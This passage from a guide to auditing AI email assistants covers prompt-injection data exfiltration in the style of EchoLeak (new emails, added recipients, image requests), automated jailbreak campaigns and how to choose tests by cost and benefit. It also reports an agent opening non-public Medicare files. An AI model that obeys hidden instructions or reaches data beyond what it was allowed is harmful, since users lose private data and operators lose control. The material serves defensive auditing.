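| A stranger's text reaches the model | Yes, through the inbox | Only if the user pastes it in |
| The model can read private information at the same time | Yes, in other messages | Only if the user pastes that in too |
| Information can leave without anyone approving it | Yes, by email, if the product doesn't ask for confirmation | Only if its window loads images or previews of links |

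The sending assistant can email the information out directly, which is a simpler route than Copilot's. This route is the weak point, so the auditor should vary it. In different versions of the test, the hidden instruction could be to send a new email, add a recipient to a reply the user has requested, or include an image in the assistant's answer. The auditor should monitor all traffic leaving the test system, because the mail server's records would not show an image request.

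Asking the drafting assistant's maker whether its window loads images may be enough to decide whether to test the scenario. If the window displays only plain text, the scenario's last step can't happen and the auditor can drop the scenario. If the window loads images, a short test is worthwhile.

Rerunning Aim Security's original email would show very little, since any vendor may have blocked that exact text. Variations of it are worth keeping, and the auditor should rerun them when the maker changes the model, the filters or the way the product displays answers. The auditor learns more from a clean result after a new display feature is added than from a tenth clean result on the same version.

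### The Air Canada ruling and the drafting assistant

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered what the chatbot on Air Canada's website had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

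Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt could have checked the linked page. The tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and a customer had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Unlike EchoLeak, this was an incident, because a customer lost money. The general sequence is that a system states a rule its operator doesn't have, the statement reaches a customer who relies on it, and the operator must honour or dispute it. The exchange took place in November 2022, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The scenario still applies to language models, because they also invent rules.

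The drafting assistant can produce every link except the delivery of the statement to the customer. For that, an employee has to send the draft. The weak link is therefore whether the employee notices the false rule. An auditor could ask the assistant to answer a customer who wants a refund after 60 days, and vary what the employee pastes in:

- the full policy, which allows 30 days
- a policy that covers refunds but gives no deadline
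- no policy, and a request for a "warm, reassuring reply"

The draft fails if it states a deadline or makes a promise that the pasted text doesn't support. In the last version, a good draft would leave a gap for the employee to fill in. The auditor can then mix the failed drafts with sound ones, give them to a few employees, and count how many of the failed drafts they would send. The risk is modest if the employees catch nearly all the errors, but if they miss most of them, the drafting assistant has much the same problem as the chatbot.

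The ruling is limited legal evidence because this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and the case concerned a chatbot that dealt with customers directly. But a company would probably find it even harder to disown a letter its own employee had signed.

The sending assistant needs the same test, and the result should count for more if replies can go out without a person reading them first. EchoLeak would add almost nothing to an audit of the drafting assistant apart from the images, while the Air Canada case, though less dramatic, applies to both products.

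### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

An auditor can't learn from single cases which kinds of failure are common. OWASP tried to address this in the 2026 edition of its top-ten list of risks. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' votes. This time, according to a ReversingLabs interview with Steve Wilson, who founded the project, it collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to read them. Of these records, 6,639, or 86 per cent, contained enough detail to sort into categories. OWASP's announcement of the list (OWASP, 2026) refers only to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

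The votes made up 75 per cent of the ranking and the incident data 25 per cent. The project leaders' reason, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), was that one "noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The incident data still carried enough weight to move an entry where it disagreed sharply with the votes.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Votes and incident data |
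|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the votes, outside the top ten by number of incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agreement that it deserved a high rank |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or overloads a service) | 10 | 6 | Voters gave it more weight than before |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the votes, near the top by number of incidents |

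A weighted average of ranks would not have produced this order. If prompt injection came first in the votes and eleventh in the data, it would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure, at about second in both, would average about 2 and rank first. OWASP therefore probably combined scores that also reflected how far apart the entries were, or adjusted the result by judgement.

Not all of the 6,639 records are incidents in the strict sense, because many came from vulnerability databases, where an entry describes a flaw that may never have hurt anyone. EchoLeak, for example, has no known victims but would qualify for such a collection.

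### Two readings of the gap

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the argument that teams fight these attacks hard, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. If this is right, practitioners' votes correct the data, because practitioners see the blocked attacks that are missing from the databases.

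Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest gives this some support because its defences stopped most of the attacks that worked on the model. In a real company, those attempts would have left no public trace. How records are classified could lower the count further. EchoLeak began with a prompt injection and ended in disclosure, so a classifier that gave each record a single label might have filed it under disclosure.

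A sceptic would say that practitioners vote for the risks they know and are paid to prevent. Many of them work in security, where the job is to stop attackers, and misinformation usually has no attacker. The voters ranked it near the bottom when it was near the top of the incident data. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, points out that Wilson, who co-led the project, is also an executive at the security company Exabeam, and advises reading his account of the list with both roles in mind. This possible bias doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence besides the votes.

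The defence effect is also too convenient as an explanation. Anyone who thinks a risk is serious could attribute a low incident count to good defences, whether or not anyone was attacking. A researcher could test the explanation by comparing companies with strong and weak defences. If it is right, the weakly defended companies should suffer more successful attacks. Records of blocked messages would also help. A lack of incidents is better evidence of good defences at a company that has blocked 5,000 hidden instructions in a year than at one whose filter has never caught any.

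The contest shows convincingly that prompt injection can work and that defences can hide it. But it doesn't measure how often outsiders try it on ordinary companies, so it can't establish that the risk deserves first place. The misinformation result is harder to explain away, because voters underrated a problem that people had already recorded. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that practitioners still judge misinformation by how people used language models in the past, when a wrong answer stayed in the chat window, although another program may now act on it.

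The votes and the data agree on excessive agency, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show that agents have become more dangerous per use. ReversingLabs quotes an engineer who recalls that most applications in 2024 were chat windows or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents were the norm. More agents would cause more incidents even if each one was as safe as before. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need the number of uses, which a list of incidents doesn't provide.

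An auditor doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the list ranks risks across all applications and the audit concerns only one. Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, recommends naming the product feature that makes each category of risk possible. For the drafting assistant, misinformation would move to the top, and excessive agency would drop out because the product can't act. For the sending assistant, prompt injection, disclosure and excessive agency would stay near the top, and misinformation would join them whenever a reply contains facts. The auditor of the sending assistant should also consult OWASP's separate list for agents, first released in December 2025.

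A risk's fall in the OWASP ranking is not evidence that systems are safer. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to another program without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the category. Respan advises recording which edition of the list an audit used. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so an old finding can mislead a new reader.

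### What never reaches a record

Much of the harm that people notice goes unreported. A company whose assistant sends a salary table to the wrong employee will probably apologise privately and say nothing in public. The Air Canada case is on record because one customer pursued a claim for a few hundred dollars, and many people in his position would have given up. Press coverage also distorts the record, since a minor error by a famous company's chatbot may attract more articles than a serious one at a regional insurer.

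People can only report harm they notice. An employee targeted by a successful EchoLeak attack would have seen nothing alarming. An applicant who loses a job because an assistant invented a fact in a reference letter may never see the letter. These failures are particularly important for an auditor because an auditor, unlike an ordinary user, can plant a known error or secret and check where it ends up.

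Successful defences also leave gaps in the incident record, which can mislead whoever decides which defences to keep. If a filter has prevented every attack for two years, the absence of incidents may look like a reason to remove it. An auditor should ask what would happen without the filter before treating a clean history as evidence that the risk is low.

New capabilities have no incident history. When a maker first lets an assistant send email, its previous years without a misdirected message are irrelevant. The categories used to record incidents can also lag behind new risks. Respan reports OWASP's remark that some risks newly covered by its list, such as instructions hidden in images, had already led to incidents before they were added.

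New reporting duties will fill some of these gaps. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller notification at 72 hours. Penalties can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the law governs products rather than how companies deploy agents, and this duty concerns exploited vulnerabilities, so it would not cover an assistant that emails the wrong person without an attacker's involvement.

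### What a clean history can prove

A maker may say that its product has been in use for months without a failure. To work out what that proves, suppose that each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean history, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a history only 5 per cent of the time:

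(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It agrees with Kaur's figure of 299 clean runs for a failure rate of 1 per cent.

Suppose the sending assistant has sent 6,000 emails in a trial, none of them to the wrong person. Its failure rate is then probably below 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. An office that sends 1,000 emails a day could still misdirect up to one every two days, or about 125 in a working year.

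Even this bound assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the chance of a noticed failure is *pd* and the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). If they notice one misdirected email in five, the trial shows only that the rate is below 1 in 400, which could still mean two or three a day. An auditor can improve the estimate by checking the recipients in a sample of sent messages instead of waiting for complaints.

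The bound also holds only if future uses resemble past ones, and an attacker can make sure they don't. Employees may have used Copilot many times without a known leak, but an auditor couldn't learn from their questions how it would respond to an email written to exploit it. For hostile input, the auditor has to test the attack directly.

### The Medicare case

In 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A year earlier, many auditors would probably have judged such a scenario far-fetched, and a search for earlier examples would have given them little reason to include it in their tests.

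An auditor who had considered each link separately might have reached a different conclusion. The scenario needs an agent that can browse the web, a site that leaves some files unprotected, and a tendency for the agent to open whatever it can reach without checking whether it should. OpenAI's Operator had been available since January 2025. Failures to restrict access were also familiar, and Respan notes that they head OWASP's 2025 list of risks to ordinary web applications. Only the agent's behaviour was uncertain, and an auditor could have tested that in an afternoon with a mock website containing a staff document that opened without a password. An auditor could have worked out this route in advance, though the agent may have reached the Medicare files by another one.

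Whether an auditor has good reason to run the test depends on the product. An auditor of a browsing agent in 2025 did. For the drafting assistant, the scenario is still exotic, because the product can't open a website. The scenario would become relevant to the sending assistant if the maker let it follow links in emails.

Almost any event looks foreseeable in hindsight once somebody has divided it into ordinary steps, but a series of plausible steps can still be improbable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario happens about 3 per cent of the time. Checking the steps shows that a scenario is possible, but the auditor still has to weigh its likelihood, its severity and the cost of a test.

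One case also can't show how often auditors wrongly dismiss a scenario, because nobody hears about the many they dismissed correctly. Auditors could estimate this rate by keeping dated lists of rejected scenarios, with a reason for each, and comparing them with the following year's incidents.

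## Proportionality: how much testing a risk deserves

After listing credible scenarios, an auditor must decide how much work each one deserves. That depends on likelihood and severity, but also on what the test can change, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer has already decided that its email assistant will block every email until the user presses a button. Spending a week measuring how often the model asks for permission unprompted would then change nothing, however serious a misdirected email might be.

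A proportionate test can be slow or expensive. Watching 20 employees to see whether they read confirmations might take two weeks and still be proportionate, because the maker may be relying on those confirmations to stop every other kind of mistake. Running a public set of harmful requests overnight costs little, but the money is wasted if nobody will act on the result.

Likelihood alone is also a poor guide to how much to test a risk. The drafting assistant may misplace a comma every day and invent grounds for a dismissal only once a year, but the invented grounds deserve far more of the auditor's time.

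Lawyers use "proportionality" to discuss how heavy a duty or penalty the law may impose, rather than how much testing a risk deserves. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer security in finance, applies the principle to both duties and penalties. Article 4, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 Proportionality principle* (2022), adjusts a firm's duties to its size, its overall risk profile and the complexity of its business. Article 50, in the official text on EUR-Lex, requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A small firm may therefore have lighter legal duties, but that doesn't determine how much testing its product deserves. A two-person company whose assistant emails medical test results to a clinic's patients may need to test more than a large retailer whose assistant suggests product names.

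### Materiality and the audit risk model

Financial auditors can't check every transaction in a large company, so they have to decide how much checking is enough. They start from materiality. An error is material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. At a company with a profit of $50 million, the auditor looks for material errors, such as an invented sale of $20 million, and accepts that some trivial ones, such as a missing taxi receipt, will remain.

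The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the board that oversees audits of American public companies, defines four kinds of risk:

- **Audit risk** is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong.
- **Inherent risk** is how prone an item is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls.
- **Control risk** is the risk that those controls won't prevent or detect the error in time.
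- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

The standard says only that audit risk is a "function" of the others. Fieldguide, a company that sells audit software, gives the formula that students learn:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5 per cent and estimates control risk at 0.5. For an item with an inherent risk of 0.8, the highest acceptable detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the auditor needs procedures with at least an 87.5 per cent chance of finding a material error. For an item with an inherent risk of 0.1, the limit is 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 1, so the auditor would meet the target without any further checking.

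An AI auditor can apply this reasoning to emails sent to the wrong person. Inherent risk would be the chance that the assistant tends to misaddress emails, and control risk the chance that the confirmation step fails to stop them. If a faulty assistant misaddresses one test email in 20, the auditor needs 41 attempts to bring detection risk below 0.125, since 0.95^41 is about 0.122. Fieldguide adds that an auditor who doesn't test the controls has to set control risk at its maximum. Here, that would mean assuming that confirmations give no protection, which would lower the acceptable detection risk to 0.0625 and raise the number of attempts to 55.

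The formula has no term for severity, which matters a great deal in AI. An error counts as either material or immaterial, so the calculation is the same for one just over the threshold as for one a thousand times larger. That is tolerable for a single set of accounts, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to compare harms as different as an embarrassing email and a death.

Financial auditors also set materiality to protect one group, the people who rely on the accounts. A leak of one employee's salary would be immaterial to investors but would matter to the employee. An AI auditor therefore needs a separate threshold for each group the system can harm, and should write these thresholds down before testing. For the assistant that sends messages, one confidential message to an outsider might count as material, but an awkward greeting would not.

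Financial audits and AI audits also differ in timing and repair. Accounts describe a period that has ended, whereas the maker of an assistant can change its model next week. A company can correct a wrong figure in its accounts, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, with little progress toward a fix.

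Two warnings from financial auditing still apply. Fieldguide notes that software can now check every transaction, which removes the risk of an unlucky sample but doesn't help an auditor who is checking against the wrong criteria. Even the largest public test set has the same limit. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns that auditors who concentrate on errors may overlook fraud. Red teams spend their days imitating attackers, so they are more likely to have the opposite bias and overlook honest mistakes.

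### Threat-led testing of banks

Banks in Europe have a method for choosing a few attacks and testing them in depth. Its name is TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), from the European Central Bank, describes the main steps:

1. The bank selects its critical or important functions, which are those whose disruption would materially harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Ten is usually the maximum. For each system that supports them, it sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers such as altering a payment record.
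2. An outside company gathers threat intelligence. It studies which real attackers might target the bank, how they work, and what weaknesses they could find from outside. It then drafts a broad set of scenarios.
3. The bank selects at least three scenarios. Between them, they must cover an interruption of service, the corruption of data and the loss of confidential information.
4. Testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks without the knowledge of its defenders.

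The scenarios should concentrate on what is "realistic rather than theoretically possible". One of the three scenarios may depart from the threat intelligence, for instance to try a technique that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, because they have less time than real attackers, who may have months to get past an obstacle.

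DORA makes such tests compulsory for some firms. Article 26, which Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* reproduces, requires one at least every three years and lets the authority adjust the interval to the firm's risk profile. Because the tests are complex and can disrupt live systems, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) restricts them to firms for which they are justified. Authorities can exempt even a bank that meets the size criteria if its risk profile and its importance to the financial system don't warrant a test. According to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, firms must test critical systems by other means at least once a year, and again after major changes or incidents. Proportionality affects both which firms must run the most demanding test and what each test contains.

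An AI auditor can use a small version of this method. For the sending assistant, the auditor could list the assistant's functions in a morning, pick three scenarios that involve different kinds of harm, and base two of them on known attacks. Leg-ups are useful too. To test whether the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a message, the auditor can place the message directly in the inbox instead of spending three days getting it past a spam filter.

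The full method suits AI less well. It starts from attackers, but an AI system can fail without one, for example when a user types an ambiguous name. An audit that allowed only one scenario without an attacker would have to choose between the wrong recipient, the invented promise and the mass mailing. The bank also selects its critical functions mainly by how their failure would affect the bank. Sinha and colleagues observe that security red-teaming has mostly dealt with harm to the organisation itself, whereas AI systems can also harm people outside it, such as an applicant who loses a job over a false reference.

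AI flaws also differ from common software flaws, which, according to Sinha and colleagues, tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a badly set access control. AI systems fail in ways that people routinely don't predict, sometimes only in rare situations. A team can learn a lot about one path through a bank's network by following it in depth, but a red team that has tested one wording of a request may know little about the next. A three-year interval between tests is also far too long for a product whose maker replaces the model several times a year.

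### What a test is worth

Neither financial auditors nor bank testers have a way to compare tests of two risks when one harm is thousands of times worse than the other. An AI auditor can make that comparison by estimating the value of each test:

value of a test = *w* × *d* × *f* × *L* − *C*

Here *w* is the chance that the weakness exists, *d* is the chance that the test finds it if it exists, and *f* is the chance that the maker then fixes it. *L* is the expected yearly loss if the weakness stays in the product, and *C* is the cost of the test.

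The formula calculates a test's benefit as the reduction in expected loss. Without the test, the expected loss is *w* × *L*. With the test, there is a *w* × *d* × *f* chance that the weakness exists, the auditor finds it and the maker removes it, which prevents the loss. If any of the three probabilities is zero, the benefit is zero, however severe the harm.

Auditors are most likely to forget *f*. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to develop fixes. A red team can therefore do excellent work and still prevent nothing if the product team is too busy to fix what it finds. *f* also depends on where the fix has to be made. Nobody may know how to make the model resist every hidden instruction, but the maker can easily remove its permission to send attachments to strangers.

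*L* should include everyone's losses. A maker that counts only its own legal bills will undervalue the test, because most of the harm from a leaked salary falls on the employee.

The formula leaves out other effects, which an auditor can add where they matter. If a fix prevents only half of the loss, the benefit is half as large. The same is true if users would have reported the weakness after six months anyway. A clean result can also have value if a customer is waiting for it before deciding whether to buy.

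### The nuclear study and the email test

The figures in this comparison are invented. They show how the calculation works and which of its inputs matter most.

| | Nuclear-misuse study of the drafting assistant | Wrong-recipient test of the sending assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | It answers dangerous nuclear questions that it should refuse | It sends confidential messages to the wrong person |
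| Chance that the weakness exists | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the test finds it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the maker fixes it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected yearly loss if it exists | $100 | $200,000 |
| Benefit of the test | $7.50 | $72,000 |
| Cost of the test | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Value of the test | −$39,992.50 | $64,000 |

The $200,000 could come from 20 misdirected emails a year across all customers, at an average cost of $10,000 each. The $100 needs more explanation, because it seems absurdly small for a nuclear disaster. It is the product of three numbers:

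0.01 serious attempts a year × 0.000001 added chance of success × $10 billion of damage = $100 a year

The added chance is the assistant's marginal contribution, which is one in a million on the premise that the assistant adds almost nothing to what the underlying model and open sources already provide.

Better testing would not rescue the nuclear study. If the weakness certainly existed, the study were certain to find it and the maker were certain to fix it, the benefit would still be only $100. The result depends far more on the marginal contribution:

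| Added chance of success per attempt | Benefit of the nuclear study |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $7.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $750 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $7,500 |
| About 1 in 190 (0.53%) | $40,000, which equals the cost |
| 1 in 20 | $375,000 |

The study therefore breaks even at an added chance of about 0.5 per cent, more than 5,000 times the assumed figure. An increase that large is hard to believe for a writing assistant that repeats what anyone can read elsewhere. It would be plausible if a customer had connected the assistant to a nuclear plant's security procedures, and the study could then easily be worth its cost. An auditor who disagrees with the verdict should look for evidence about what the assistant adds, because whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $20 billion affects the result much less.

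Other inputs also affect the threshold. If serious attempts were ten times as frequent and the damage ten times as great, the study would break even at an added chance of about 0.005 per cent, which is still 53 times the assumed contribution. With a fixed budget, breaking even isn't enough, because the money could go to a better test. The email test returns $9 for every dollar spent. To match it under the original assumptions, the nuclear study would need an added chance of nearly 5 per cent.

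### When to stop testing

An auditor can use the same formula to decide how long to continue a test. Suppose that a faulty assistant misaddresses one test email in 20. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is then

*d* = 1 − 0.95^*n*

With 32 attempts this is about 0.81, close to the 0.8 in the comparison. Suppose also that most of the $8,000 pays for building the test mailbox, so each further batch of 32 attempts costs $2,000 to run and judge. A second batch raises *d* to about 0.96 and adds about $14,000 of benefit. A third raises it to 0.99 and adds $2,700. A fourth would add about $530, which is less than its cost, so the auditor should stop after the third and spend the next $2,000 on a different scenario.

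The early attempts are by far the most valuable. This favours testing many scenarios moderately over testing one exhaustively, unless a failure is both very rare and very harmful. If the assistant misaddressed only one email in 1,000, 32 attempts would have a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. The auditor would then need thousands of attempts, or a different kind of test, such as giving the assistant only requests with ambiguous names.

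### Guessed likelihoods

Critics can object that almost every number in the formula is a guess. Nobody has measured how often a new assistant misaddresses email, let alone how often somebody seriously tries to attack a nuclear plant. Multiplying four guesses gives an answer that looks more precise than it is.

This is true, but an auditor who avoids numbers still has to choose what to test. Spending five weeks on nuclear misuse and none on recipients implies a view about likelihood and severity, but nobody can examine that view until the auditor states it. Written estimates let a colleague say "0.9 is too high, because this maker took a year to fix the last one".

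It also helps to check how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the verdict. If the auditor halves all three probabilities for the email test, the benefit falls from $72,000 to $9,000, which is still more than the test's $8,000 cost. Halving the yearly loss as well would reduce the benefit to $4,500, and the test would no longer be worthwhile. The email verdict is therefore fairly robust but could be wrong. The nuclear verdict would hold even if the estimated marginal contribution were off by a factor of 1,000. When plausible estimates could support either verdict, the auditor should spend a little time improving the most uncertain estimate before paying for the test.

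Attackers are a harder problem because their behaviour depends on what they find. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism. Unlike a pump that fails, terrorists can research several kinds of attack before choosing one.

The same applies to fraudsters and the sending assistant. If hidden instructions rarely arrive today, that may be because few criminals have heard of the product. After one of them publishes a working message, the rate could rise a hundredfold in a week. For hostile scenarios, the auditor should estimate the loss once attackers know about the weakness, and check what they would try after it is fixed. If the maker stops the assistant from emailing data to strangers but still lets it load images, an attacker may switch to using images,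 and the fix will have prevented much less than *L*.

### Errors in risk matrices

Many organisations avoid estimating probabilities by using a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes mathematical problems with these tables. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

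Suppose a matrix counts a yearly likelihood above 50 per cent as high, and a loss above $50,000 as high. A risk with one high rating gets medium priority, and a risk with none gets low priority. These invented risks show what can go wrong:

| What the sending assistant does | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Priority in the matrix | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a draft contract to the wrong client | 40% (low) | $35,000 (low) | Low | $14,000 |
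| Sends out the customer list | 5% (low) | $70,000 (high) | Medium | $3,500 |
| Promises a discount that nobody approved | 70% (high) | $5,000 (low) | Medium | $3,500 |

The contract gets the lowest priority even though its expected loss is four times that of either of the other risks. In this table, the more severe harms are rarer. Cox finds that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated in this way, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions. This matters for AI auditors, who often have to compare frequent nuisances with rare disasters.

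The Japan AI Safety Institute's example scale, which adds points for feasibility and impact, can go wrong in a similar way. A nuclear scenario with low feasibility and high impact scores 4, and so does a misdirected email rated medium on both, even though their expected yearly losses in the invented comparison above are $100 and $200,000 respectively.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined the criticism of risk matrices using a public-health example about tainted blood, accept that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. An auditor could use one in a meeting to sort 60 scenarios roughly. But Cox warns that its categories can't be the basis for allocating resources effectively, because they leave out what a countermeasure costs and how much risk it removes. The auditor should estimate the cost and the risk reduction separately for any scenario that is both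 rare and severe, and for scenarios close to the cut-off.

Like the matrix, the value formula can mislead when an auditor multiplies the averages of related quantities. Suppose that half of the mailboxes produce one misdirected email a year and the other half produce nine, and that each misdirected email costs $100 in one half and $10,000 in the other. Multiplying the averages gives a yearly loss of 5 × $5,050 = $25,250 per mailbox. The true average is $45,050 if the mailboxes with more mistakes are also the ones where each mistake costs more, and $5,450 if they are the ones where each mistake costs less. An auditor can avoid this error by calculating the loss separately for payroll and marketing mailboxes.

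### Catastrophes that dominate the sum

Someone might also accept the arithmetic but dispute the inputs. A disaster could cause so much more than $10 billion in damage that even a one-in-a-million contribution to it would outweigh every misdirected email. An auditor who is unsure how large the contribution is should also allow for it being much larger.

Uncertainty raises the benefit. Suppose the auditor is 99 per cent sure that the added chance is one in a million, but allows a 1 per cent possibility that it is 1 in 100. The average added chance is then about 1 in 10,000, and the benefit of the nuclear study rises from $7.50 to about $760, almost all of it from the unlikely case. That is still far below $40,000, but the study would come close to breaking even if the auditor saw a 10 per cent possibility that the added chance was 1 in 20.

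The auditor should do a quick check of that possibility before running the full study. In an hour, the auditor can ask the maker whether any customer works at a nuclear site and which documents the assistant can open. If no customer does and the assistant can't open any documents, the large contribution becomes much less likely. If a customer runs a power plant, the auditor has a specific reason to investigate further.

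Raising the assumed damage without limit doesn't help an auditor choose, since it would justify a full study of every catastrophe for every product. Still, there is a good reason not to rely on expected loss alone. It treats one $10 billion loss as equal to a million $10,000 losses, although a society can recover from the small losses and may not recover from the large one. If a product has a credible path to an irreversible disaster, an organisation can reasonably require a minimum amount of testing regardless of the expected loss. The drafting assistant has no such path, so this rule would not require the nuclear study. Auditors who keep some time for open exploration may also notice paths that nobody has thought of.

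### Automated attacks

Automation can greatly reduce the work of running tests, so choosing between them may seem unnecessary. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that an AI agent from the security firm Dreadnode let one person launch 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The operator described goals in ordinary language, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them and scored the replies. Attacks on agents can also take little effort. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that an automated attacker working on customer-management software typically averaged two to five rounds to succeed.

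Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, give the details of the Dreadnode exercise. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals with three types of attack and five ways of presenting the requests, and made 7,727 individual trials. It reported a success rate of 85 per cent. Its own results need careful reading:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
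| Full success | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial success | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85 per cent figure matches the 573 "findings" the agent recorded, of which 152 had low severity. Full and partial successes add up to only 421, so the 152 low-severity findings were apparently refusals. A manager who read only the headline could think the model failed far more often than it did.

The scoring has other weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that the same model, Kimi 2.5, served as both attacker and judge, partly because more cautious models refuse to write some kinds of attack. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges share the biases and failures of the models they assess. They also say a full assessment would take days rather than hours. They didn't compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. The target was a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the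 success rate is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

Automation lowers the cost of running attacks, which is only part of *C*. A person who spent two minutes checking the result of each of the 674 attacks would need more than 22 hours, over seven times as long as the agent took to produce them. Help Net Security concludes that the valuable skill is now triage, or deciding which of several hundred findings matter for a particular product.

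Fixing the problems takes time too. If the agent reports 573 findings and the maker can deal with 50 before the next release, less than 9 per cent will be fixed by then. Extra findings then add almost nothing unless they are more serious than the ones already waiting, and false alarms use up time that engineers could spend on real flaws. Auditors therefore still need to choose what to test, even when attacks are easy to run.

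Automation helps most when a program can recognise a failure without judgement. For the wrong-recipient test, it can compare the address on each outgoing message with the correct one. If that cut the cost of another 32 attempts from $2,000 to $100, the fourth batch would become worthwhile, because its benefit is about $530. A program could put nuclear questions to the drafting assistant just as quickly, but a specialist would still have to judge whether the answers were correct and useful. Even a few minutes of the specialist's time would cost more than the study's $7.50 benefit.

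## Realism: making the test resemble deployment

Realism is how closely a test matches the conditions under which people use the system, or will use it. An auditor can pick the right scenario and run it many times, yet learn little if the system behaves differently in the test than in use. In the formula for a test's value, this lowers *d*, because the test can miss a weakness that exists.

### Four lines of realism

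A test can match real use, or fail to, along four lines:

- **The situation** is what is happening and what is at stake. An employee who asks the sending assistant to forward a contract is in a realistic situation. One who announces that she is about to commit fraud and would like help usually isn't.
- **The actor's behaviour** is how the user or attacker goes about it. Real users write "can u send sam the figures" and change their minds halfway. Real outsiders don't know what is in the inbox.
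- **The technical environment** covers the standing instructions, tools, files, filters and error messages. A mailbox that contains six messages, all about salaries, is unlike any that an employee has.
- **The mix of cases** is the proportion of ordinary, odd and hostile requests. If half the test messages are attacks, an assistant that refuses nearly everything will look good.

Which aspects of realism matter depends on the audit's question. To find out whether a hidden instruction can make the assistant send an email, the auditor needs a faithful technical environment but not a realistic mix of cases. To estimate how many emails a week will go to the wrong person, the auditor needs both.

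### Realistic does not mean likely

A test can be realistic even if the event it depicts is rare. A criminal might take over a supplier's mailbox and join an existing conversation about an invoice only once in ten years at a given office, but the auditor can still stage this realistically with a plausible thread, a believable sum and a user who wants to leave by five. A test of an everyday task, such as moving a meeting, is unrealistic if the calendar holds one appointment and the colleague's name is "Test User 2".

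A scenario's likelihood helps determine how much testing it deserves, while a test's realism depends on how well the auditor builds it. People who confuse the two may dismiss a rare scenario as "unrealistic" or accept a crude test because its subject is familiar.

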